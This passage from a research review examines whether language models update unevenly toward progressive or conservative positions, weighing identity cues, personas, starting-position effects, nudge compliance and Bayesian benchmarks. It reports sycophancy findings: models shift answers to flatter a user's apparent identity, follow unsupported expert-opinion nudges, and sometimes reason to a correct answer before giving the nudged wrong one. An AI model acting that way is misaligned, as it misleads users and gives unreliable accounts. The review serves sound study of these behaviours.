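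Fu and colleagues found that models more susceptible to a user's identity tended to be less susceptible to a user's opinion (rank correlation −0.76 across 13 models). They measured susceptibility as the gap between a model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning cues. For identity, the gap was 15.8 points in Kimi-K2.5 and 4.6 in Llama-3.3-70B. For opinions stated without an identity, it was 10.3 points in Llama-3.3-70B and −5.2 in Kimi-K2.5, which moved against the user's opinion.

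A user's identity sometimes influenced the models more than the opinion the user gave. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right by almost seven points. The exact size of these shifts is uncertain because the judge models' average scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings on 100 responses to prompts that included both an identity and an opinion.

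How much a user's identity sways a model does not predict even how much a stated opinion will sway it, so it is a poor basis for predicting how the model will respond to a corrected fact. A stated opinion at least makes clear which conclusion the user favours and why.

### Choosing whom to answer

A model can also treat users differently by answering some and refusing others. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) measured this in 7,500 conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Scripted users revealed their politics gradually through their views on a topic, without naming a party. They then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing a view.

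On abortion, the direction of the asymmetry depended on the system and on whether the measure was willingness to answer or the position taken:

- GPT-5.5 almost always answered. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, it averaged 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing, 8.40 at the liberal end and 4.82 at the conservative end. It therefore moved about 1.6 points for strong liberals and 2.0 for strong conservatives.
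- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions it did take were moderate on average, so the asymmetry was mainly in whom it answered.
- Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time. When it did answer, it took strongly anti-abortion positions with strong conservatives but stayed near or below the midpoint with liberals.

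GPT-5.5's nearly even shifts are especially relevant because it started only moderately left of the midpoint and had room to move both ways. The comparison is approximate because the baseline includes only first answers, while the other averages also include answers given under pressure.

A questionnaire that accepts only a one-letter answer cannot detect Claude's pattern, and averaging can hide it if researchers score refusals as neutral. In Timoneda's example, with refusals scored at 5, the midpoint of the scale, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Yet Grok 3 had adapted to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. The two sets of conversations were five months apart, so a clear asymmetry in one version may not last.

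### From identity cues to corrected facts

An identity cue contains no evidence, so the shift that follows it cannot measure acceptance or pass-through. In the policing case, a model told only that the user is a Republican may become more favourable to the patrols because it assumes that she values order more highly, or because it is sycophantic. The first changes the value premise and the second bypasses the reasoning, but neither corrects the factual premise.

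Models can also adapt to users on value-laden questions without changing their answers on well-established facts. Timoneda found that four of the six systems gave climate sceptics and people who accepted the science almost the same answer about climate change, with averages less than 0.2 points apart on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.5 was one of the four, even though it had adapted readily on abortion. Grok 4.3, the main exception, called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated in about a quarter of its answers to sceptics. Gemma 4 stayed close to the consensus when it answered sceptics, but it took a position only about half the time. Climate change is an easy case because models have seen the scientific consensus many times in training, which isn't true of a table that a user has just pasted into the conversation.

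A user's identity may affect which facts a model uses, even when the model does not dispute them. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the judges marked 9% of baseline responses for presenting one side's facts or arguments while leaving out the other's. Adding an identity raised this to 20%, with the news event unchanged. After a correction, a model could similarly accept the new figure but leave it out of its reasoning.

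The large shifts for Republican users show that the models can give conservative answers. If one of them rejects a sound correction that favours the conservative side, the cause must be something other than an inability to state the conclusion.

Identity effects could also distort a test that never mentions the user's politics. In Timoneda's conversations, systems inferred a user's general ideology from a few remarks on one topic. A user who pastes in a table showing that patrols reduced deaths may therefore look conservative to the model. If the model endorses the patrols, it may be responding to the table, to the user's apparent politics, or to both. A model that weighs evidence evenly could seem to favour conservative-direction corrections because it moves further for users it takes to be conservative.

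## The view that unequal movement reflects where models start

A model can move further in one direction without responding more strongly to users who push that way. One that already gives mostly progressive answers has more room to move right than left. On a scale from 0 (fully conservative) to 100 (fully progressive), a model that starts at 80 can move at most 20 points left but 80 points right. If it gave in completely to users on either side, it would move four times as far right as left.

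This explanation fits some of the evidence well and some of it badly. How well it fits also depends on how researchers correct for the model's starting position, because two reasonable corrections can give different results about which direction the model favours.

### How far personas move a model

Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments with assigned personas, in which researchers instruct the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Like an identity cue, a persona contains no evidence, but it describes the model's role rather than the user.

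In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered as 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and then again with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each person's description.

Without the labels, most answers fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the test. On its economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10, the right-authoritarian label moved the three largest models 4.7 to 5.6 points to the right, while the left-libertarian label moved them only 0.9 to 1.8 points to the left. For one of these models, Llama-3.3-70B, starting position could explain the whole difference only if the model began at about −7, most of the way to the left end. In a small check with 100 personas, GPT-5.1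 also moved visibly further with the right-authoritarian label than with the left-libertarian one.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, published in July 2026, argues that such results may reflect where models start. The researchers gave a 70-statement questionnaire to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model completed it ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 personas, giving 63,700 responses. The personas were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in three strengths. The strongest left-wing persona, for example, regarded all wealth as structural theft.

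The researchers measured displacement, which is how far a persona moved the model from its baseline, and proximity, which is how far the model still was from the end of the scale that the persona pointed toward. A lower proximity figure means that the model ended closer to its target. For the strongest personas, the averages on a 100-point scale were:

| Persona | Displacement | Remaining distance to target |
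|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |

The right-wing economic persona moved the models further, but the left-wing one brought them closer to its target. All of the seven models except Grok 4.3 started left of centre on economics, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing target. The researchers conclude that a study reporting only that models are easier to steer rightward may be describing where the models started.

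Proximity has the opposite flaw. A left-leaning model that ignored both personas would still end up closer to the left-wing target because it started closer to it. A fairer comparison is the share of the available distance that the model moved under each persona.

The paper does not calculate this share, but its published averages are enough to estimate it. If 100 is fully left on the economic scale, the models averaged 92.15 with the left-wing persona after moving at most 37.76 points, so their average baseline was at least 54.4. With the right-wing persona, they averaged 11.48 after moving at most 51.97 points, so the baseline was at most 63.5. For any baseline between those limits, both personas moved the models roughly 80% of the available distance. Starting position therefore explains nearly all of the asymmetry on economics.

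### Where starting position is not enough

The social scale does not fit this pattern, because the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one did and also brought them closer to its target. All seven models started on the progressive half of that scale. By the same calculation, the authoritarian persona covered 66% to 74% of the available distance, and the libertarian one covered at most 45%.

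Part of the reason may be that the social scale runs from tradition to progress, while these personas are mainly about authority and liberty. A libertarian may want the government to leave people alone without wanting society to change. The questionnaire's government scale measures authority and liberty directly, and the models started near its middle, at about 56 out of 100. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.9 points toward authority, about 89% of the available distance, and the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 points toward liberty, about 67% of the available distance. An asymmetry therefore remains even when the models start near the middle.

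The researchers call this a difference in magnitude, not compliance, because every persona moved the models in the intended direction. But a model can shift as intended in both directions and still respond more strongly to one side. The authoritarian persona may also have been more forceful. Each persona had only one wording, and the strongest authoritarian one described order as sacred and human nature as sinful and weak. Neither scale directly measures left and right, because authoritarian governments can be left-wing.

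When Bernardelle and colleagues added the left-libertarian label, three of their four smallest models moved right on economics. Starting position cannot explain this, because a lack of room can shorten a leftward move but cannot reverse it. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, moved 2.83 points right under the left-libertarian label and only 1.59 points right under the right-authoritarian one. One possible cause of the reversal is that "libertarian" often refers to free-market politics in the United States, although the experiment did not test this.

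Any correction for how much room a model has to move also assumes that the model can reach the end of the scale. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, five of the seven models gave economic answers that were less left-wing under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle-strength one. If a model's answers stop short of the left end, it has less room to move left than the distance from its starting point to that end.

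A baseline score near the center can also be misleading. A model that mostly answers "neutral" can get the same score as one whose progressive and conservative answers balance out, but the two may respond very differently to attempts to shift their answers. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" for 81.6% of its answers, compared with 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### Three measures of the same change

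Suppose that a model answers the same question 100 times and gives the progressive answer 80 times. A conservative push lowers its support for that answer from 0.80 to 0.50, and a comparable progressive push raises it from 0.80 to 0.90. There are at least three reasonable ways to compare the changes:

| Measure | Conservative push | Progressive push | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 0.30 | 0.10 | Conservative |
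| Share of room to move | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 | Progressive |
| Change in log-odds | 1.39 | 0.81 | Conservative |

The raw change matters to someone who wants to know how the model behaves in practice, because it shows how often users would see a different answer. The conservative push changes 30 of every 100 answers, and the progressive push changes 10.

The share of room is the number of answers a push changed divided by the number it could have changed. The conservative push changed 30 of the 80 progressive answers, or 37.5%, while the progressive push changed 10 of the 20 conservative answers, or 50%. By this measure, the progressive push was more effective.

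Log-odds measure how strongly the model responded, treating the push as evidence. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds are 1.39 (ln 4) at a probability of 0.80, 0 (ln 1) at 0.50, and 2.20 (ln 9) at 0.90. The conservative push from 0.80 to 0.50 changed the log-odds by 1.39, while the move from 0.80 to 0.90 changed them by 0.81.

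This scale is useful because, in probability theory, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects its strength. The conservative push divided the odds by 4, while the progressive push multiplied them by only 2.25. To match the conservative push on this scale, the progressive push would have had to raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. To match it by share of room, a probability of 0.875 would have been enough. The progressive push raised the probability to 0.90, between these two values, so the two corrections give opposite results about which push had the larger effect.

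Log-odds are the most natural choice for a mirrored pair of factual corrections, since the two corrections should be equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions. But a model could assign a conclusion a probability of only 80% and still state it every time, so the frequency of its answers may not match the probabilities it assigns. Log-odds are also unstable near the ends of the scale. Changing one answer, from 98 progressive answers in 100 to 99, shifts the log-odds by 0.70, almost as much as a move from 80 to 90.

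### Correcting the identity-cue results

The identity-cue experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel looks different on the same measures. They acknowledge that a ceiling on leftward movement is a natural explanation for the asymmetry they found. Their correlations between baseline lean and movement are as consistent with a ceiling as with accommodation to the user, so the correlations cannot show how much of the asymmetry each explains.

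Törnberg and Schimmel's item shares allow another check. The table below is a recalculation that they do not report themselves. It uses the midpoint of the six models' range in each condition: 73.5% of answers closer to Democrats without a cue, 89% with the progressive cue and 28.5% with the conservative one.

| Measure | Conservative cue | Progressive cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 45 | 15.5 | 2.9 |
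| Share of room to move | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.8 |

Correcting for room almost eliminates the asymmetry for a model at the midpoints, while log-odds leave the conservative cue with nearly twice the effect.

The midpoints hide differences between models. With the conservative cue, only 14–15% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 remained closer to Democrats. The cue therefore covered at least 78% of these two models' room to move right, wherever they started within the baseline range. The progressive cue covered at most about 71% of any model's room to move left, so both models moved further under the conservative cue even after correcting for starting position. The model with the most answers still closer to Democrats under the conservative cue (43%) covered between 39% and 44% of its room to move right. The progressive cue covered at least 40%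 of every model's room to move left, so the asymmetry may have disappeared or reversed in that model.

These figures are only a rough check, because a share of items is not a probability. Each question counts as closer to one party or the other, so a large shift changes the share only if it crosses the dividing line, and a small shift that crosses it counts in full. The log-odds of the share also do not measure the strength of evidence.

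Törnberg and Schimmel's eightfold ratio relies on a distance measure that usually cannot reach zero, because a model gives one answer to each question while Democratic respondents are spread over several. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' average distances from Democrats ranged from 0.172 to 0.313 without a cue and from 0.168 to 0.222 with the progressive cue. GPT-5, which started closest at 0.172, ended slightly further away, at 0.186. If the lowest achievable distance is not far below these values, some models had almost no measurable room to move left, and the eightfold ratio exaggerates the difference in how they responded.

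### Arguments for distant positions

A persona or identity cue indicates what position the model should take, so a model that complies will move further if it starts further away. But a model can reject an argument for being too far from its own view.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how models' responses to an argument depend on the distance between their initial answer and the position argued for. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a seven-point scale. They then reminded each model of its most likely answer and argued for a specific position on the other side of the scale, one to six points away.

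The models generally moved a smaller share of the way toward distant positions than toward nearby ones. When an argument advocated a position one or two points from the model's own, GPT-4o's average position moved 31% of the way toward it. When the advocated position was at least four points away, GPT-4o's average position moved only 7% of the way. The corresponding figures were 46% and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% and 13% for GPT-5.4. The decline was statistically significant in five of the eight models. Qwen-2.5 responded about equally at both distances, and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved 4% of the way toward nearby positions but 28% toward distant ones.

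When a model is given an argument, starting farther from the position argued for does not reliably make it move more. GPT-4o moved about 0.6 points toward the nearby position (31% of a two-point gap) and about 0.35 points toward the distant one (7% of a five-point gap). GPT-5.4-mini moved farther toward the distant position, about 1.2 points compared with 0.9, although it closed a smaller percentage of that gap.

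Arguments for extreme positions might also be worse. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each argument for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the position it advocated, without telling Claude how far that position was from the model's own. After they adjusted for these ratings, length and emotional tone, the estimated effect of distance changed by only 3–19%.

The dilemmas had no party labels, but the result suggests how a progressive baseline could produce directional asymmetry. A left-leaning model starts further from many conservative positions than from progressive ones, so it might reject more conservative arguments even if it responded the same way to all arguments at a given distance. This would help explain why the models Elbouanani and colleagues tested favoured progressive arguments, although the researchers did adjust for a coarse measure of initial distance.

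Starting position can therefore explain both why models move further to the right than to the left when given personas and why they accept the left more readily when given arguments. But if the explanation can account for either result after the fact, neither result is good evidence for it. To test the explanation, a researcher would need to predict how much each model should move from its starting position and the type of push.

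Distance may matter less for facts. Wang and Koch repeated the experiment with four models on 17 factual questions, and distance had no significant effect for three of the models. However, the models had already answered these questions correctly and the arguments were for wrong answers, so resistance was justified at every distance. The experiment does not show how the models would respond to a true correction far from their own answer.

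### An asymmetry that remains after correction

A medical study comes closer to testing how models respond to factual evidence. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive-care records to see how models revised their estimates of the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In 4,545 cases, they held the model's previous estimate fixed and changed the new respiratory measurements to indicate a worse condition in one version and a better one in the other.

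Strong evidence of deterioration raised the estimated risk by an average of 45.2 percentage points, while matched evidence of improvement lowered it by 25.6. Since many patients may have had more room for their risk to rise than to fall, Zeng and Zhang divided each increase by the distance to 100% and each decrease by the distance to zero. They then subtracted the second share from the first, so a positive result means a stronger response to deterioration:

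| Strength of evidence | Difference in raw change (percentage points) | Difference in share of room |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4.8 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 12.1 | 0.061 |
| Strong | 19.7 | 0.158 |

The correction slightly reversed the asymmetry for subtle evidence but did not remove it for moderate or strong evidence. Zeng and Zhang also divided the cases into four groups by the model's previous estimate. With strong evidence, the model responded more to deterioration than to improvement in all four groups, but the difference was 0.324 in the lowest-risk group and 0.036 to 0.067 in the others. Much of the overall result therefore comes from patients whose estimated risk had little room to fall.

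This asymmetry concerns health, not politics, and a doctor might have good reason to react more strongly to signs of danger. But it shows that a model can respond unevenly to matched factual evidence for reasons other than having less room to move in one direction.

Zeng and Zhang also varied the starting point by telling the model that its previous estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, while keeping the patient's measurements the same. Raising the supplied estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points. The starting point therefore affected how the model judged the patient as well as how far its estimate could move. If political conclusions work the same way, two models could accept the same corrected death count and still disagree about the patrols because only one had previously supported them.

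## The view that models yield to pressure from either side

Chat models often change a moral answer merely because a prompt claims that experts or most people disagree with it. On one view, this general compliance, together with the topic and wording of the question, explains more about how models update than ideology does. A difference in how models respond to progressive and conservative pressure could then come from the questions that researchers happened to ask.

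The largest experiment behind this view, reported in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, collected 972,000 responses from nine models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers asked each two-option question on its own, then again with a note claiming that experts or most respondents favoured one option. These nudges came in three strengths and gave no reasons. The 1,000 factual questions covered common misconceptions and academic subjects. The 2,000 moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as correct.

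A helpful nudge pushes toward the benchmark's answer and a misleading one pushes away from it. The study compares two rates:

- The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that helpful nudges correct.
- The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially right answers that misleading nudges overturn.

Their ratio is *A* = BCR / HCR. If *A* is above 1, the model follows helpful nudges more often than misleading ones. If it is 1, the model follows both equally. With the strongest nudges, the averages were:

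| Questions | BCR | HCR | Mean *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

The mean *A* averages nine ratios, so a few high values can raise it. GPT-4o had a factual *A* of 3.26, but three of the smaller models followed misleading factual nudges more often than helpful ones. On moral questions, every model's *A* was between 0.92 and 1.17.

Asking the models to reason for a sentence or two before answering raised both moral rates to about 51%. Telling them not to conform to outside opinion without evidence cut the rates to 16–17%. Neither instruction made the models significantly more selective. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had followed a misleading nudge. In 35% of the factual cases, the model reasoned to the right answer and then gave the wrong one. In 82% of the moral cases,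 the reasoning itself had incorporated the nudge.

### Why the moral result says little about left and right

Because "direction" here refers to the benchmark's answer, a model could follow helpful and misleading nudges equally and still strongly favour one political side. Suppose that it follows 60% of nudges toward progressive conclusions and 20% of nudges toward conservative ones, and that the benchmark agrees with each side half the time:

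| Nudge | Progressive nudges followed | Conservative nudges followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Misleading | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |

Here *A* is exactly 1, although the model follows progressive nudges three times as often.

The moral result also has a weakness that has nothing to do with politics. Before any nudge, the models' answers matched the ETHICS labels 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, sorting those answers into "right" and "wrong" splits them at random. Nudges against the two groups would then succeed equally often, even in a model that carefully evaluated every nudge by its own moral standards.

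The researchers tried to rule out ambiguous questions by looking only at those where at least seven of the nine models had agreed. *A* stayed near 1, at 0.94. But the study's case counts imply that the models' answers to these questions matched the benchmark's labels only 51% of the time, even though the models mostly agreed with one another. The mismatch could reflect a problem in how the researchers turned the items into two-option questions, or a real difference between the models' moral judgements and the benchmark's. In either case, the 0.94 result is weak evidence that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

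Compliance is high and does not depend on the labels. Under the strongest nudges, the models abandoned about 37% of their moral answers without being given a reason. The rate ranged from about 11% for Llama-3.1-70B to 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

Fu and colleagues offer some evidence that compliance is separate from a model's own politics. They assigned five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, which changed each model's baseline stance but had little effect on how far a user's opinion or identity moved it. But models that yield readily to a user's identity tend to yield less to a user's opinion, so a model's compliance can't be described with a single number.

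### Stable and unstable topics

The same model can keep its stance on one political topic and reverse it on another. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tested this in *PReSS* with 12 models and 19 economic propositions from the Political Compass Test. They presented each proposition in three ways: alone, with a supporting argument, and with a counterargument. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. They counted a stance as stable if it survived the arguments and unstable if it reversed.

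Because chat models mostly lean left, the researchers created right-leaning ones by training left-leaning models on right-wing preference data. The table shows how often each type of stance occurred:

| Baseline stance | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stable | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Left, unstable | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Right, stable | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Right, unstable | 17.1% | 21.1% |

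Left-leaning models took the right-wing side on 27.6% of topics, and right-leaning models took the left-wing side on 34.3%. A model's overall leaning therefore does not reliably predict its stance on any one topic.

Ideology still seems to matter in these figures. In the left-leaning models, 62% of right-wing stances were unstable, compared with 48% of left-wing ones. If that difference is real, these models would abandon conservative stances more often than progressive ones, which is a directional asymmetry. But the published percentages imply only about 42 right-wing stances in this group, so the difference could be due to chance. The test also counts a stance as unstable if it reverses after an argument in its favour, which is not yielding in the usual sense.

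A single model's political stances were much more stable on some topics than on others. Kabir and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B, which leans left overall, three different sets of arguments. On about a quarter of the propositions, including one linking freer markets to freer people, its stance stayed the same nearly every time and was mostly left-wing. On protectionism, it usually took the right-wing side and kept it about two-thirds of the time. On many other topics, its stance stayed the same in 40% of tests or fewer.

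Models also tended to give more varied answers on unstable topics when asked the same question repeatedly. In the best case, this variation distinguished an unstable topic from a stable one 78% of the time. Some apparent yielding may therefore occur because the model had no settled answer to begin with.

*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) used all 62 propositions from the same test and found similar differences between topics. Models changed their answers readily on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation and whether charity is better than social security. *PReSS* gives the charity proposition as an example of a stable left-wing stance, so a topic's stability can differ between experiments.

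Models barely moved on some propositions, including the claims that "our race" has superior qualities and that nobody can feel naturally homosexual. Kaur attributes some of this rigidity to safety training. A chat model's usual answer to both claims is likely to be the progressive one, so the pushes that fail would mostly be toward the conservative side. Topic and ideology are then compatible explanations. A model could show directional asymmetry because the topics on which it barely moves are mostly ones where it already takes the progressive side.

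### Human arguments on 107 issues

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested nine models with human-written arguments from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects cited arguments for both sides of US controversies. The models chose between two neutrally worded positions after reading no arguments, equal numbers for each side, three for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and the other four covered ten issues on which the first five had disagreed strongly.

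The models generally moved toward the side with more arguments, and adding a single argument could change their answers a great deal. After reading only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. With one argument in favour added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about removing historic statues show that strong pressure can hide an asymmetry. Without arguments, the model was evenly split. One-sided arguments moved it almost equally in either direction, raising support for removal to 100% or opposition to 97.2%. With three arguments to one, it favoured removal 93.3% of the time when most of the arguments supported it, but opposed removal only 59.4% of the time when most were against it. The shift from an even split was 43 points in the progressive direction and 9 in the conservative direction.

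This result covers one issue and one model, and the arguments for removal may have been better. Still, a test using only one-sided arguments would have missed the difference because both sets pushed the model almost to the end of the scale.

Triedman and Shmatikov do not classify the issues by ideology, and many have no obvious political side, such as whether golf is a sport. "Pro" means the affirmative position, which supports gun control on one issue and military drone strikes on another. When given no arguments, the five models tested on every issue favoured the pro side on 58–79% of issues. They often moved further toward the con side, probably because they had more room to move that way. The benchmark therefore shows that models respond to arguments from both sides, but not whether they respond equally to the left and the right.

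It also shows that a model's answer can change simply because the prompt includes arguments. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when it saw no arguments, but it never refused when the prompt included them, even when they were evenly balanced. If a researcher compares only a bare question with a one-sided argument, some of the change may come from including an argument at all, whichever side it favours.

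### A tendency to say yes

Paraphrasing a question, changing the answer format or reordering the options can also change a model's measured political positions, according to the literature review in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026). An apparent political asymmetry may come from a tendency to answer "yes" after reading an argument, regardless of which position "yes" supports.

In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven short arguments for one answer. Across models and formats, the arguments mostly increased "yes" and "I agree" answers and never reduced them. In the format where the conversation history showed the model already agreeing with each argument, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 13 of the 30 questions, up from three without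 arguments.

However, the arguments always supported "yes", never "no", so the experiment cannot fully separate persuasion from a tendency to agree. Cisneros-Velarde partly addressed this by replacing the arguments with ones about unrelated questions. When the replacements came from a different subject area, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to only five questions, so the content of the original arguments probably explains most of their effect on that model. But Gemma 3 4B went from seven "yes" answers to 11 with relevant arguments and to 10 with unrelated ones, which looks more like a tendency to agree.

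He concludes that sycophancy cannot be the main explanation, because unrelated arguments had less effect. That does not follow, since relevant arguments also reveal which answer the user wants.

Kaur did test arguments in both directions. The table shows each model's average answer to the 62 propositions, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, when the argument was in the same message as the question:

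| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Refuting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

Llama 3.2 moved toward agreement even when given arguments against the proposition. This did not happen when the argument came in a second message, after the model had answered. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, moved after arguments against the proposition but hardly at all after arguments for it.

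Some models are also biased towards "no" when nobody is trying to persuade them. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. In English, replacing two named options with "yes" and "no" made all five models choose the "no" side more often. Four of the five were still biased towards "no" when the question asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. Legal classification differs greatly from political argument, but the result means researchers cannot assume models are biased towards "yes".

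Either habit could look like a political asymmetry. Suppose a tester always asks "Should the city end the patrols?", so that "yes" is the progressive answer. Based on the evidence alone, the model would change 30 answers in 100 in either direction, but its habit of saying "yes" adds ten changes toward "yes" and prevents ten toward "no". The model then changes 40 answers after the progressive correction and 20 after the conservative one, so it appears twice as responsive to progressive corrections. Asking whether the city should keep the patrols would reverse the result, which is why researchers use reverse-worded items.

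A tendency to say "yes" cannot easily explain the large left–right gap in the debate experiments by Elbouanani and colleagues. Most of the propositions lean right as worded, so this tendency would have helped the conservative side. A tendency to say "no" would have helped the progressive side, but the conversion results already adjust for whether the user argued for or against the proposition.

### Can equal averages hide opposite asymmetries?

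A model can yield equally to both sides on average while favouring different sides on different topics. If it follows 60% of progressive pushes and 20% of conservative ones on immigration, and the reverse on trade, it follows an average of 40% in each direction. The differences between topics in *PReSS* make this possible, but Kabir and colleagues did not test whether it happens.

The debate experiments are the best available check on whether opposite asymmetries cancel out, and they show no sign of this. In Elbouanani and colleagues' conversion results, radical-right users did worse than the average of the other groups in every topic category, especially on international issues, social norms and authority. When users of every outlook defended both sides of each proposition, the differences between topics shrank but did not disappear.

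That comparison concerns the user's political outlook, not the position the user is pushing the model toward. Models might still move more easily toward the progressive position on one topic and toward the conservative position on another, even if radical-right users are less persuasive on both.

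## The view that unequal updating can be justified

On this view, directional asymmetry alone does not prove bias, because there can be good reasons for a model to update more in one direction. An unbiased model should change its factual beliefs by the same amount in response to two equally strong factual corrections, one in each political direction. But its conclusions need not move equally, and real corrections are seldom equally strong.

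### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule is the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In log-odds form, it is a sum:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of evidence, is the probability of seeing that evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Because the prior odds are a separate term in Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the reasoner believed before.

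In the policing case, suppose that a table showing a rise in deaths is four times as likely to turn up if the patrols raise deaths as if they cut them. Anyone who sees the table should lower the log-odds that the patrols cut deaths by 1.39 (ln 4), but the change in probability depends on the starting point:

| Belief before that patrols cut deaths | Belief after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30 |
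| 70% | 37% | 33 |
| 90% | 69% | 21 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 |

Evidence can change conclusions even more unevenly than it changes probabilities. Someone who judges only by lives saved, and who expects a rise or a fall to be equally large, will favour the patrols whenever the belief is above 50%. The table therefore reverses the conclusion of someone who starts at 70% but not of someone who starts at 90%. If a model is more confident in one mistaken premise than in its mirror image, equally strong corrections can reverse one conclusion and leave the other unchanged. Both updates are sound, but Bayes' rule takes the starting confidence as given, so that confidence may still be biased.

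*BASIL* applies Bayes' rule to a model's own stated probabilities. It asks the model how likely a claim is, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, and how likely the claim is given the evidence. The last answer should match what Bayes' rule gives from the others. This tests coherence, and a biased model could pass it. For example, a model might rate a study as weak evidence only because the study helps conservatives, then update by the small amount that its rating implies.

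The ratings also depend on how the model is asked for them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking a model directly for the log-likelihood ratio produced inflated figures, often with the wrong sign. Asking it to rate how typical the evidence would be under each hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 10, worked better.

Some models can calculate Bayesian updates well when they are given the probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models classify invented proteins from experimental results, with every relevant probability in the prompt. The models strayed far from the Bayesian answer within a few experiments when they didn't reason step by step, but three recent open-weight models came close to it on the simpler version of the task with reasoning switched on. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*,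 Imran and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated more coherently.

Political corrections don't come with those numbers, and models are less consistent when they have to produce their own. When Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events in separate conversations, the answers broke a basic rule of probability in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of violations fell to 10%. A model that sees the two halves of a mirrored pair in separate conversations may therefore treat them differently without any political cause.

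### When one correction is better supported

The simplest justification for unequal updating is unequal evidence. Suppose a model gives 80% probability (odds of 4 to 1) to its mistaken premise in each version of the policing case. The progressive-direction correction comes from a source that gets the direction of a change in deaths right 90% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The conservative-direction correction comes from a source that is right 60% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

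| | Progressive-direction correction | Conservative-direction correction |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the mistaken premise, before | 4 | 4 |
| Divided by | 9 | 1.5 |
| Odds after | 0.44 | 2.67 |
| Probability after | 31% | 73% |
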